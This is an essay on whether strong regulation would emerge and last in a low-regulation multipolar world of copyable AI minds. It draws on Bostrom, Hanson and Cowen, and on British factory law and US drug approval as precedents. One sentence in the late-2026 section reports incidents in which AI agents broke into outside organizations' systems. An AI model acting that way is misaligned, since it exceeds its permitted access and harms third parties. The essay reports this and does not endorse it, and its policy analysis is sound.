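# How governments would respond to a lightly regulated world of many powerful AI agents, and whether strong regulation would last

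## The low-regulation scenario and the question it raises

A multipolar scenario is a future in which no single AI, company or state takes control of the world, and the outcome depends on trade, competition and bargaining among many powerful parties. Its opposite is a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own authority. Most of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about futures that one machine intelligence might come to dominate, but chapter 11 discusses the multipolar case. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked on the multipolar case since the 1990s.

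Their scenarios overlap a good deal. Artificial minds that can do human jobs become cheap, companies copy them by the million, and governments do little about it. Human wages collapse. The artificial minds work most of the time for very little pay, and their employers delete many of them when the task is done. In January 2015 Katja Grace, who was running a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked how people would respond to such a world, and whether strong regulation would emerge to prevent it. These questions are more about politics than technology, and much of the evidence on them comes from history.

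### What the scenario assumes

Grace's notes for the session on the opening of chapter 11, *Superintelligence 17*, describe a scenario in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and the law strongly protects property. Secure property needs courts, police and registries, so this world still has a state. It reliably enforces ownership and contracts but regulates almost nothing else. It is reasonable to ask whether a real government would enforce property rights so well while doing so little else.

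Hanson's favourite substitute is the brain emulation, or "em", a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the person did. Hanson (2012) explained in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that making one would require a lot of fast parallel computing, a scan of a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Combining the scan with the cell models should produce an em that responds to a question or a job offer much as the original person would.

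Nobody has emulated a human brain, and today's AI systems are trained on data instead. But little of Hanson's economic argument depends on brain scans. He first derived falling wages and exploding population for "robots" in general, meaning machines that factories can make and that do most of what people do at work, and only then narrowed the discussion to ems. Emulation matters more for the moral questions, because an em remembers being human and feels human, which makes its complaints harder to dismiss than those of an AI trained on data.

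### Wages, capital and population

Suppose a machine can do a clerk's work, at the same speed and to the same standard, for $2 an hour. (The dollar figures here are invented.) A clerk who asks for $15 an hour would cost her employer $13 more for the same work, so the employer uses the machine, as does every rival who wants to stay in business. To get the job, the clerk has to accept $2 an hour. If she did 50% more work per hour than the machine, her hour would be worth $3 at most. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, $2 an hour comes to $4,000, which would not cover her food and housing in a rich country.

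Competition among owners would keep the machine's price near $2, even though its owner would prefer to charge $14. A trained program takes moments to copy, so owners can add machines quickly. A shortage of skilled people can last for years, because a human worker takes two decades to raise and train. While machines rent for $14 and cost $2 to run, somebody can profitably add another and rent it out at $13, and this continues until the price is close to the cost. Without competition, a monopolist could hold the price up, and human wages would then have a higher ceiling.

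In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's (brain emulation's) hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs as ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. If hardware and utilities cost $2 an hour, almost all wages would be no more than about $8 an hour.

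The income goes to owners instead. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, capital earns all of it, whereas in Hanson's book wages take a rising share of world income. Much of this difference is probably due to classification, because Bostrom counts AIs as capital and Hanson counts ems as workers. Under either classification, a human with only labour to sell would struggle to earn a living.

Bostrom, Grace and Hanson disagree more substantially about how humans would live. Bostrom imagined a majority of very poor people getting by on savings or state payments, in a world full of medicines and pleasures they mostly could not afford. Grace thought this unlikely, provided that people own some capital, nobody steals it or tricks them out of it, and their numbers do not grow too fast. Hanson is more optimistic. He reasons that if the economy doubles every week, so does an investment portfolio, and at that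 rate $1,000 grows to more than $1 million in ten weeks. He compares humans in this world with today's retirees. Nobody kills retirees and takes their savings, partly because doing so would threaten institutions on which everyone else relies. Grace's and Hanson's arguments depend heavily on property being secure, and they don't apply to people who own nothing at the start.

The last economic feature is population growth. Minds that copy themselves most make up a growing share of all minds, so the population grows until resources run out. Bostrom thought in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a population of uploaded minds (his term for emulations) might double in days or less.

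### How the minds would live

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives examples of how ems would work. A company with a thousand programming jobs finds one brilliant, hard-working programmer and runs a thousand copies of her. Ems get tired, because human brains do, but a hospital can give a surgeon's em one full night of sleep and save a copy of it in the morning. The em operates until it tires, and the hospital then deletes it and starts the rested copy for the next patient, so the em never needs a second night of sleep. A company can handle holidays in a similar way by giving the original em every day off. Each morning it makes a thousand copies, works each of them for twenty-four hours and deletes them all. This keeps 1,000 of the 1,001 ems at work, though every copy remembers a life of leisure and starts its day in a good mood.

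Hanson thinks this life would mostly not be terrible. He expects ems to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting an afternoon. He also points out that a poor em need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or dirt, since it lives in a virtual world where comfort costs almost nothing, and that old ems can retire cheaply by running very slowly. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) asked why the makers of ems would not threaten them with pain if threats get more work done. Hanson's own framework makes this question harder to answer, because he expects fierce competition to weed out less productive practices and lists more punishment on the job among the results.

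Consent does not settle the matter either, because employers choose whom to copy, and they will choose people who do not mind. Grace's notes on the next part of the chapter, *Superintelligence 18*, record Bostrom's worry that these minds might be much like slaves in practice, and that selection might favour those who like it.

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a stranger possibility, in which uploads can rent mental functions from specialist suppliers. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because a rented module is better and cheaper. Then it rents its language skills, and eventually an executive module to manage its goals and assets. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose ground. The result may be a rich and technically brilliant civilization that is good for no one, because no one in it is conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but competition has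 eliminated play, love, art and conversation, leaving only drudgery. Bostrom claimed only that nothing in past evolution gives grounds for confidence that either outcome will be avoided.

### Cowen's objection

Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, rejects the first assumption. In remarks that Grace quoted in her notes, he said that smart machines "will always be complements and not substitutes". A complement makes a worker's effort more valuable, as a better oven does for a baker, while a substitute does the work instead. Cowen's example was a doctor who had just spoken, whose job sounded to him like that of a therapist, friend, persuader and motivational coach. He did not believe a machine would take it. He expected people who are good at working with machines to become extremely wealthy and employ others as something like personal servants, and he said the servants of the very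 rich earn a fair amount. He added that comparative advantage still applies, so even someone who is worse at everything gains by specializing in what they are least bad at and trading.

Grace wrote that, over the long term, automation seems to have complemented human labour more than it has replaced it. But she found it hard to imagine a human earning more than a machine costs to run once the machine can do everything a human can.

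Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side would gain much. If $2 machines can do every job and owners can always make more of them, a human can still find work, but at about $2. Human wages could stay higher where customers want a human as such. A patient who wants a person at the bedside will not accept a machine at any price, so that kind of work has no cheap substitute. This leaves the derivation intact, and the dispute between Cowen and Bostrom is over how much of the future economy will consist of such work.

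Nobody knows how much human work AI will replace. In their June talk *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) complained that economists lack even basic measurements, such as how consumer demand responds to prices, and do not properly track which jobs are appearing and disappearing. They advised working backwards from several outcomes, including one where labour's share of income stays the same and one where it falls to zero, and asking what would explain each. The outcome also matters for regulation, since people whose wages hold up have less reason to demand it.

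### Why Hanson leaves governments out

Hanson uses low regulation as a starting point for analysis, not as a prediction that states won't intervene. In his 2012 talk he called the competitive, low-regulation case "our standard reference point" for discussing interventions, and said he was not arguing against having regulations. *The Age of Em* gives low regulation as an example of an assumption he might choose because it is simple and supports further analysis. In a research proposal to the funder Open Philanthropy, he separated predicting likely outcomes from recommending choices, and offered to do the predicting.

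A low-regulation baseline is a forecast of what competition would produce if governments did little. Economists often use such baselines as a starting point for judging policies. To learn what a tax on copying minds would achieve, for example, they first need to estimate how many copies people would make without it. Hanson is only modestly confident in his own baseline. According to figures quoted by Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to be usefully informative about at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% if one does not take them for granted.

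Still, the baseline has two gaps. Hanson chose to describe the world after the transition has settled down, and set aside how people react in the first years of surprise, when governments would act. He also says little about the people who would run those governments. The Econlib critic complained that the book contains next to nothing about the lives of biological humans, yet they will hold all the votes, public offices and armies when the first ems or their equivalents arrive.

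When Hanson does discuss regulation, he is pessimistic. He said in 2012 that only draconian global intervention could stop human wages from falling to the cost of the machines. In the book he says that strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. These are political claims that should be tested.

### Grace's question

One of the research directions Grace listed in the eighteenth session of the reading group was to ask what responses the low-regulation outcome would provoke, and in particular "is any strong regulation likely to emerge that avoids the features" described in that part of the chapter. That part is about how artificial minds would live. It also covers the poverty of biological humans, but most of it concerns overwork, copying, deletion and the possible loss of consciousness. A law that protected human wages but let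 companies treat artificial minds as they pleased would therefore avoid only some of those features.

Strong regulation here means binding rules, with inspection and penalties, that change what competitors do. Guidance and pledges do not count. Grace did not ask how long such rules would last, but this matters a great deal because rules that lapse after ten years only postpone the scenario. So a second test is whether a rule is durable, meaning that it is still binding and enforced after the alarm that produced it has faded.

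Readers who commented under her post focused on enforcement. One suggested that limits on reproduction would most likely require a singleton. Another proposed giving rights and votes to whole families of copies, and someone replied that any system becomes feasible once you assume a monopoly on power that can enforce any law. These comments imply that strong regulation would depend on a single power able to enforce it, a prediction Bostrom had worked out a decade earlier. Two other predictions compete with it.

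### The competition prediction

Bostrom began with the bad case, in which minds that never rest, or are not conscious at all, out-earn minds that make time for friendship and pleasure. He thought a society that wanted to preserve the second kind had no hope of doing so mainly by preventing the first. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and no practical and decent policy would make those people disappear. The society could instead change what is profitable by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing minds that keep them, and it could ban the most dangerous types of mind outright.

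This might work inside one country, but the policy reduces output, and the country has rivals. Suppose two powers start with economies of equal size, and one grows at 10% a month while the other, because of its taxes and bans, grows at 8%. These rates are unrealistic today, though slow by the standards of Hanson's em economy. The regulated power would have about 34% of their joint output after three years and about 10% after ten. Selection would now act on states rather than minds, and it would favour the states that did not regulate. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, since only a singleton has no outside competitor.

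His idea was broad enough to include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. A treaty that truly bound every relevant state would come close. He also expected governments to react early, because a power that foresees losing ground may scale back its policies before a rival overtakes it. The prediction can therefore be tested over fairly short periods. If he is right, costly rules should weaken when competitors abroad do not share them, and the prospect of losing ground should often be enough to weaken them.

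The argument applies only to rules that lower output, and some rules barely reduce it or even help business, for instance by making customers trust a product. It also holds only if a shrinking share of the world's wealth leads a country to lose the rule. Bostrom distinguished between running out of resources and holding a declining fraction of them. A country with a declining share may regret it, but it can keep inspecting its own factories unless someone conquers it. Bostrom also did not recommend a singleton without reservation. It might lower some risks and raise others, such as the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

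### The backlash prediction

On this view, the scenario would prompt governments to intervene before it fully developed. Mass unemployment or a frightening accident would give voters a reason to demand action, and officials would have their own reasons to act because they could lose tax revenue, authority and perhaps their jobs. These people hold power at the start, including the power to pass laws, seize equipment and jail company directors, and they would probably use it as their incomes fell by 90%.

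Forecasts in which humans gradually lose influence tend to leave out the possibility that a successful backlash will interrupt technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these forecasts, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress.

But an angry public protects itself first, and it may save its own wages while caring nothing for the minds that do the work, who have no votes. A participant in the seventeenth session pointed out a problem with giving them votes: if virtual minds can vote and can also reproduce by spending money, then money can buy elections. Another thought that people would avoid this problem by refusing to treat such minds as persons. The backlash prediction is therefore strongest where the victims are voters, and the harder test is whether states have ever imposed costly rules on behalf of those who cannot vote.

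### The incapacity prediction

Governments might want to regulate but be unable to. Samuel Hammond made this case in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute. He argues that institutions depend on how hard it is to find things out, strike bargains and enforce rules, and that when technology changes this quickly, slow governments fall behind. He gives taxis as a small-scale example. Cities used to license cabs, but then ride-sharing apps offered their own ratings and tracking. In New York, by his figures, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years. Private companies took over much of the governing of that market from a public commission.

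Hammond then wrote a scenario for the United States, with dates, in which fairly strong regulation emerges but does not last. Around 2028 to 2031, the White House and Congress take steps to regulate the leading AI companies, and the most powerful models must pass safety evaluations. In the early 2030s, economic activity grows beyond what agencies can monitor. Machine-made filings overwhelm some agencies, the rate of tax audits collapses, and enforcement bodies cover only a small fraction of what they are legally responsible for. Private arbitration and automated compliance services fill the gap. By the 2040s, powerful computers are so common that the safety rules for AI break down, and whoever owns the infrastructure decides which systems can be deployed.

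He offered this as the default if American government changes little or not at all, and the scenario depends mostly on that condition. He expected some countries with more trusted civil services to adapt. Winter and Bullock (2026) start from the same worry in *Radical Optionality*. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build up the ability to regulate competently in case they need it.

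Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a related reason for pessimism. They worry less that states will lose the ability to regulate than that states will no longer need to serve their citizens. Today a government depends on its people for taxes, labour and soldiers, and this dependence reinforces formal controls such as voting. As AI replaces human work, the dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a largely sympathetic reply, does not find the link between taxation and representation particularly crucial. But it agrees that preventing disempowerment would be very hard and would require coordination on an unprecedented scale.

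How regulation fails would help show which version is right. If Hammond is right, regulators should fail because they lack staff, data and technical skill, even when the law and politicians support them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments may have the means to regulate but should lose the will to do so, first where the state no longer needs the people a rule protects.

### How close is late 2026?

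Today's world already resembles Hanson's scenario in some respects. Companies run very large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. One trained model can run as a great many agents at once, so the copying that Hanson described for ems is already ordinary practice, though with software that wasn't derived from a brain. But humans run every state, the agents own no property and earn no wages of their own, and human pay across the economy has not dropped to the price of computing. Whether the agents have experiences is an open question. Supply is also much more concentrated than in Hanson's crowded markets, since only a few frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) provide the models for the strongest agents. That should make regulation easier, because there are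 few companies to inspect. Governments have also had some early practice in responding, after the incidents of 2026 in which agents broke into the systems of outside organizations.

### Questions for the cases

No one can run the scenario to see which prediction is right. But states have faced many smaller problems that share some of its features, in factories, medicines, cloning, farming, automated finance, and weapons and chemicals that cross borders. They have also begun to write rules for AI and to respond to what agents have done. We can compare these cases by asking five questions about each.

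1. Who was harmed, and could they move the state? The backlash prediction needs victims who can vote, strike or sue, or else allies who will do it for them. Artificial minds would start with none of these powers, as children and animals do.

2. Could anyone identify the responsible party? A mill has an owner and an address. Software that copies itself between rented computers may have neither. The question matters especially for licensing, a rule that no one may sell or use a product until an authority has approved it, because a licence needs an applicant.

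3. Could outsiders see a breach? A missing guard on a machine is visible to anyone who walks in, and a deleted copy of a mind might leave no trace. When the parties are states, the problem is one of verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

4. What did compliance cost against rivals? This is the main test of the competition prediction. A rule that adds 1% to costs and binds every competitor is a very different thing from one that adds 30% and stops at the border.

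5. What became of the rule? Legislatures can repeal a law, but they can also delay it, riddle it with exemptions or starve its inspectors of money. In the United States there is also pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides the laws of individual states. A rule may survive on paper through all of this except repeal and pre-emption, so the thing to look for is whether anyone was still enforcing it twenty years later.

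## British factory law: machines, wages and the first inspectors

Britain industrialized before any other country, so its governments were the first to deal with machines that did skilled work cheaply and made their owners rich. Parliament protected the machines first, making it a capital crime in 1812 to break them. The first law to protect workers that anyone seriously tried to enforce came in 1833, and it covered only the young.

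### Wages during industrialization

Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Owners of capital took most of the gain, and their share of national income grew from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Wages caught up between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

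Allen attributes the recovery in wages to investment, and factory laws play no part in the explanation. New technology raised the return on investment, and owners put much of their profit into more mills and machines. After some decades they had accumulated as much capital as the technology required, and from then on wages rose in line with output. This recovery depended on machines needing people to run them, and machines in the low-regulation scenario would not.

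Other economic historians dispute the size of the gap. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer data and found that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. He also objected to Allen's calculation of labour's share of national income. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a weaver's wage stays at ten shillings a week while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. She can buy no more bread than before, but her employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay her. Labour's share of income should therefore be measured using the price of what workers make, rather than the price of what they buy, which determines their standard of living. After correcting for this, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%. Capital's share still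 grew a good deal, but at the expense of landlords.

Other estimates of wages are more optimistic. Gregory Clark's figures imply that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, looked at workers hired by the year, because earlier estimates had to guess how many days a labourer paid by the day worked. Their series implies a rise of 35%. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either optimistic series.

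Some trades also fared much worse than the average. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850, after the power loom had replaced most of them. By the figures Crafts cites, a weaver's weekly pay fell by almost three-quarters, from 23 shillings in 1805 to just over 6 shillings in 1830. Crafts warns economists against treating the industrial revolution as a precedent for AI, and his warning seems right for the economy as a whole. But the handloom weavers went through something very like the scenario, since a machine did their job for less.

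### The state protects the machines

In 1811 and 1812 textile workers known as Luddites smashed knitting frames and other machinery. An act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with seven to fourteen years in a penal colony. *The Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 made it punishable by death for the next two years. Some members of the House of Commons doubted that this would help. One objected that the bill might lead to men's deaths without preventing a single offence, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

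Courts hanged some 60 to 70 Luddites while the act was in force, but apparently none under the act, because judges preferred existing laws, according to *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812*, an encyclopedia article. In December 1813 the government proposed replacing the death penalty with transportation for life. Parliament passed the measure, although a member complained in the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill*, that the disturbances were over and it was unnecessary.

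Parliament was also removing older protections. A 1563 statute let magistrates set wages and closed many trades to anyone who had not served a seven-year apprenticeship. Parliament repealed the wage rules in 1813 and the apprenticeship rules in 1814, just as workers in declining trades had most reason to want them. Those workers could not lawfully bargain as a group until 1824, when Parliament repealed the *Combination Act of 1800*.

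So the state responded to the people whose pay was collapsing by acting against them. This is consistent with the backlash prediction, since most of the Luddites could not vote and striking was illegal.

### What the inspectors changed

Parliament passed a factory law in 1802 that limited pauper apprentices, children whom parishes had sent to work in the mills, to twelve hours of work a day. A second act in 1819 set a minimum age of nine in cotton mills and a twelve-hour limit for children. Neither act had much effect. Both left enforcement to local magistrates and unpaid visitors, and in a mill district the magistrate might well own a mill or socialize with someone who did.

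UK Parliament's history of the law describes the stricter limits in the 1833 act. Textile mills could not employ children under nine. Those aged nine to thirteen could work at most eight hours a day and had to have two hours of schooling, and those aged thirteen to eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day. The *Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833* also banned night work by the young between 8:30 pm and 5:30 am.

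But the act's important change was to create four paid inspectors, who answered to the Home Office and could impose penalties. They had about 4,000 mills to cover between them. An inspector who visited three mills every working day would have needed more than a year to visit his share once, and mill owners widely evaded the act.

The inspectors were nearly useless for the first few years, but the state now had employees whose job was to notice when its law was not working. Unlike the magistrates, they went from mill to mill, saw how owners got round the rules, and reported it to the government. At first they tended to defer to leading employers, according to *Factory reform in 1840s* (2011), a history blog, until public agitation pushed them to be more independent. By 1840 Leonard Horner, one of the leading inspectors, was arguing that defects in the 1833 act should be repaired.

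Some of those defects concerned proof of age. An inspector who suspected that a child was eight needed evidence, and Britain did not begin civil registration of births until 1837. Mills began to keep age certificates and school attendance records for the children they employed, which inspectors could check.

Working hours were harder to check. Some mills ran what contemporaries called a false relay system, in which young workers did split shifts spread over a long day, so a visitor could not easily tell whether they were within the legal limit. An inspector quoted in *Factory Acts*, another encyclopedia article, explained that it was easy to monitor how long a mill ran but not how long any one person worked, since "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other".

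This problem shaped the ten-hour laws. The act of 1847 limited women and young people to ten hours a day, and employers responded by working them in relays. In 1850 Parliament loosened the limit to make it enforceable. It raised the legal week from 58 hours to 60, but required the hours to fall within a fixed twelve-hour day with set meal breaks. An inspector who found women at their machines at nine in the evening could then tell that the mill was breaking the law without knowing when any of them had started.

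Inspectors would probably face a similar problem with artificial minds. They could meter the electricity a data centre uses, but the meter would not show how long any one copy of an AI had been working or whether it had rested. A workable rule might have to be cruder than its supporters would like, as the 1850 act was.

Parliament still supported the labour market. Less than a year after the Factory Act, it passed the Poor Law of 1834, which aimed to stop parishes from supporting able-bodied people outside the workhouse and to make life inside worse than that of the poorest labourer with a job. This made unemployment much more frightening for workers, including the parents of the mill girls whose hours Parliament had just limited.

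### Who wanted the laws

Richard Oastler began the public campaign with letters to newspapers in northern England, accusing mill owners of sacrificing thousands of children to greed. EBSCO's *Factory Act* describes the outrage as especially strong among evangelical Christians. An 1831 bill for a twelve-hour limit failed to win support. Michael Sadler, a member of Parliament, then took up the cause, and his committee collected shocking testimony about the mills. Reformers had chosen and coached some of his witnesses. Even Friedrich Engels, a critic of mill owners, rejected Sadler's report as too biased.

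Workers had their own reasons to join. An adult spinner could not run his machines without children to mend broken threads, so if the children stopped after ten hours he would probably stop too. Few members of Parliament would vote to limit the hours of grown men, whom they regarded as free to make their own contracts. Limiting children's hours was a way to shorten the men's hours too. Relays hurt adults as well, because a second set of children could keep the spinner at work.

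Some owners wanted regulation. John Fielden, who got the 1847 act through Parliament, owned a mill and had started work in his father's at the age of ten, according to the politics and history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Fielden seems to have been sincere, but the economist Howard Marvel thought other owners had a commercial motive. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Marvel argued that large steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 act because it would hurt their water-powered rivals more.

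A water mill stops when the river is low, and a limit on hours prevents its owner from running longer afterwards to make up the lost time. Water mills also used more children. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) estimates that children's share of the workforce in 1835 was 50% to 200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. A rule that raises the cost of child labour therefore costs a water mill more, and if some water mills close, the remaining steam mills can sell their cloth at a higher price.

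This plausibly explains why some owners did not fight the 1833 act, but it doesn't explain the whole movement. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes small mills and water mills as the worst in every respect and already dying out under competition, so steam mills would have won without any law. The ten-hour limit is even harder to explain this way, because steam engines were expensive and their owners also wanted to keep them running.

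The cost to mill owners strongly influenced what the law required. Silk mills, which employed a larger proportion of children than any other textile industry, were exempt from most of the child labour rules. Owners in other industries argued that they too needed children to stay competitive. Between 1833 and 1850 Parliament on the whole strengthened the rules, although the competition prediction implies that they should have weakened as foreign rivals industrialized without them. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because British cotton was far ahead of its rivals and children under thirteen were a modest part of its workforce.

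### Was child labour falling anyway?

Nardinelli thought the acts deserved little credit for the decline of child labour. He concluded, in a line quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), that technology had reduced the demand for child workers and rising incomes had reduced the supply. Steam mills needed fewer children than water mills, and self-acting spinning machines reduced the need further. In a 1788 survey of water mills, children were about two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. In a much larger survey in 1835, before the inspectors had begun to enforce the new act, workers under eighteen made up 43% of the workforce.

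That is decent evidence of an earlier decline, although the two surveys covered different kinds of mill. But the sharpest fall came just afterwards. According to the inspectors' returns, the number of children under thirteen in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce halved. Enforcement began in those years, so on these figures the law looks rather effective.

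These figures may be wrong. In *Child labour and industrialization*, You and Tertzakian (2025) looked up the names of children from the surviving records of two cotton firms in the 1851 census and found that it had missed about a third of the factory children. Correcting for this in cotton alone gives 58,000 children under thirteen in textiles in 1851, and correcting for it in all textiles gives 72,000. At one of the firms, the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children's share of the workforce rose from 18% in 1838 to 22% in 1841 before it fell. You and Tertzakian conclude that neither new technology nor the early acts quickly reduced the number of children in factories.

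Their comparison is imperfect because it sets a corrected census against uncorrected returns from inspectors, and the industry was growing. Still, it counts against both sides of the older debate. Carolyn Tuttle, an economic historian who has surveyed the subject, finds it fairly convincing that the laws did not deter employers much, because fines were small and enforcement was lax. She also reports a count in which the share of workers under thirteen rose from 4.6% in 1850 to 10.4% in 1869, while the acts were fully in force.

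The number of child workers is an odd measure of these laws, however, because they limited child labour rather than abolishing it. An act of 1844 even allowed children to start at eight, but it also cut the working day of the youngest to six and a half hours and required three hours of school. At Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1851, 36 of the 406 workers were such half-timers. Each of them counts as one child worker in the statistics, just like a child who worked twelve hours in 1830. The acts could therefore have roughly halved the working day of thousands of children without reducing the number who worked.

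Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objected to Nardinelli's treatment of child labour as a sensible response to new opportunities. She doubted that individual choice realistically described how young children ended up in factories. Her point is strongest for pauper apprentices. The founder of Quarry Bank took his apprentices from parish workhouses around the country and gave them food, clothes and lodging but no wages. No one in authority had asked the children whether they wanted to go. Copies of an artificial mind, made for a job and deleted after it, would be in much the same position.

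The 1833 act was weak at first, but its inspectorate outlasted the alarm that had produced it. Parliament extended the rules to other industries later in the century, and the factory inspectors kept working until the 1970s, when they became part of today's Health and Safety Executive. The act easily meets the test of whether anyone was still enforcing the rule twenty years later.

### AI and jobs in 2026

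AI has not yet caused anything like the collapse of handloom weaving for a large group of workers. The clearest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. In an August 2026 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is putting people out of work across the economy, and the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

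Other researchers have found almost no effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched a survey of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations. The data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks, so the study is weak evidence about the present.

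Both findings could be right. A company that expects software to do more of its junior work can stop hiring juniors and keep everyone else, which would barely change average pay or hours. Drago and Laine (2025) predicted roughly this order in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect companies to cut entry-level hiring first, because layoffs are unpopular and companies are slow to change, and to dismiss more senior people only as the systems improve and competitors put pressure on them. The gap among young workers fits their prediction, but an ordinary hiring slump that hit technology and office jobs hardest could also explain it.

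People who never got a first job are scattered and have no workplace to organize in, whereas the weavers lived in towns full of other weavers. If displacement continues to happen through reduced hiring, governments may face little pressure until it reaches people in mid-career.

A California law of 30 September 2026 targets firing decisions made by AI alone. It protects workers from a machine's mistakes and gives them a human to complain to, but a manager can still decide to replace a whole department with software. Such a rule would therefore not change what happens to wages in the scenario.

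Enforcement could also run into the relay problem. An inspector can check that a manager approved a dismissal, but it is much harder to find out whether she considered the case or simply approved two hundred recommendations in one morning.

### Taxing capital or sharing it

If wages fall because machines do the work, a government could let them fall and redistribute the income from the machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a version of this in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and a national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. Drago and Laine would rather have ordinary people own and direct AI systems that make them more productive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, puts more weight on competition policy, to prevent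 a few companies from controlling much of the world's supply of cognitive labour.

The standard objection to taxing capital is that owners will move it abroad. Suppose a data centre earns 10% a year before tax wherever its owner builds it. If one country taxes the profit at 40% and its neighbour at 10%, the owner keeps 6% in the first and 9% in the second, so they build the next data centre in the second. The first country then has less to redistribute than it had planned. If the neighbour's low rate attracts enough investment, the first country will probably cut its own rate, which is what Bostrom's prediction about competition implies for tax.

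The objection is serious, but it applies unevenly. Land cannot move, and a data centre is hard to move once built. A government can also tax sales where the customers live, wherever the computers are. A public fund can buy shares instead of confiscating them, and capital flight does not harm the shares it holds in foreign companies. Norway's state fund already owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but Norway started with oil money. A country that waits until wages have collapsed will have lost much of the tax revenue it would need to buy shares.

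### Mill owners needed workers

The British case is encouraging in one respect, because a Parliament full of property owners regulated property. But those owners needed workers. A spinner who walked out could stop a mill, and after 1824 he could legally organize with others to do it. In Carvalho's account, industrialization brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and advanced economies built welfare states to prevent that revolution. He fears that AI would end this mutual dependence. If machines produce, invent and fight, he argues, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo public education. Drago and Laine make much the same argument about states and companies, and Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about governments that no longer need their citizens.

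There are two reasons to doubt that only leverage mattered. The first is that the factory children had none and still got a law. The handloom weavers do support Carvalho, since they had little leverage once the power loom arrived and the state let their trade die. The second reason is that most adults in rich democracies can now vote, unlike mill workers in 1833. An electorate that employers no longer need could still pass a tax, at least until someone took the vote away.

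Many of the children's allies were adult workers who expected shorter hours for themselves. Human workers who care nothing for artificial minds might support limits on their treatment for equally selfish reasons. Suppose a mind costs $2 an hour to run, and a law requires an hour of leisure, with the computer still running, for every hour of work. Each hour of work would then cost the employer $4, so a human competing for the same job could also ask for $4. That is still a very low wage, but the increase would give the human a reason to support the law.

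## Drug approval in the United States: licensing after disasters

Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, whereas factory inspectors check businesses that are already running. Congress built the approval system in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a medicine had killed or maimed children. The rule is still in force, although it made new drugs much more expensive to develop.

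### From labels to approval

The first federal law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, mainly regulated labels. It banned the interstate sale of drugs whose labels misstated their ingredients or purity, and a 1912 amendment outlawed false claims about what a drug could cure, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, a medical article. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist often called the father of the act, expected enforcement to be gentle. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) describes his plan for chemists to find violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then correct them.

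By the 1930s the FDA had assembled an exhibit of harmful or useless products that were legal under the act. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists an eyelash dye that injured the eyes of several women and blinded at least one, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and a worthless "cure" for diabetes. Reformers introduced a bill to replace the act in 1933, but it stalled in Congress for five years.

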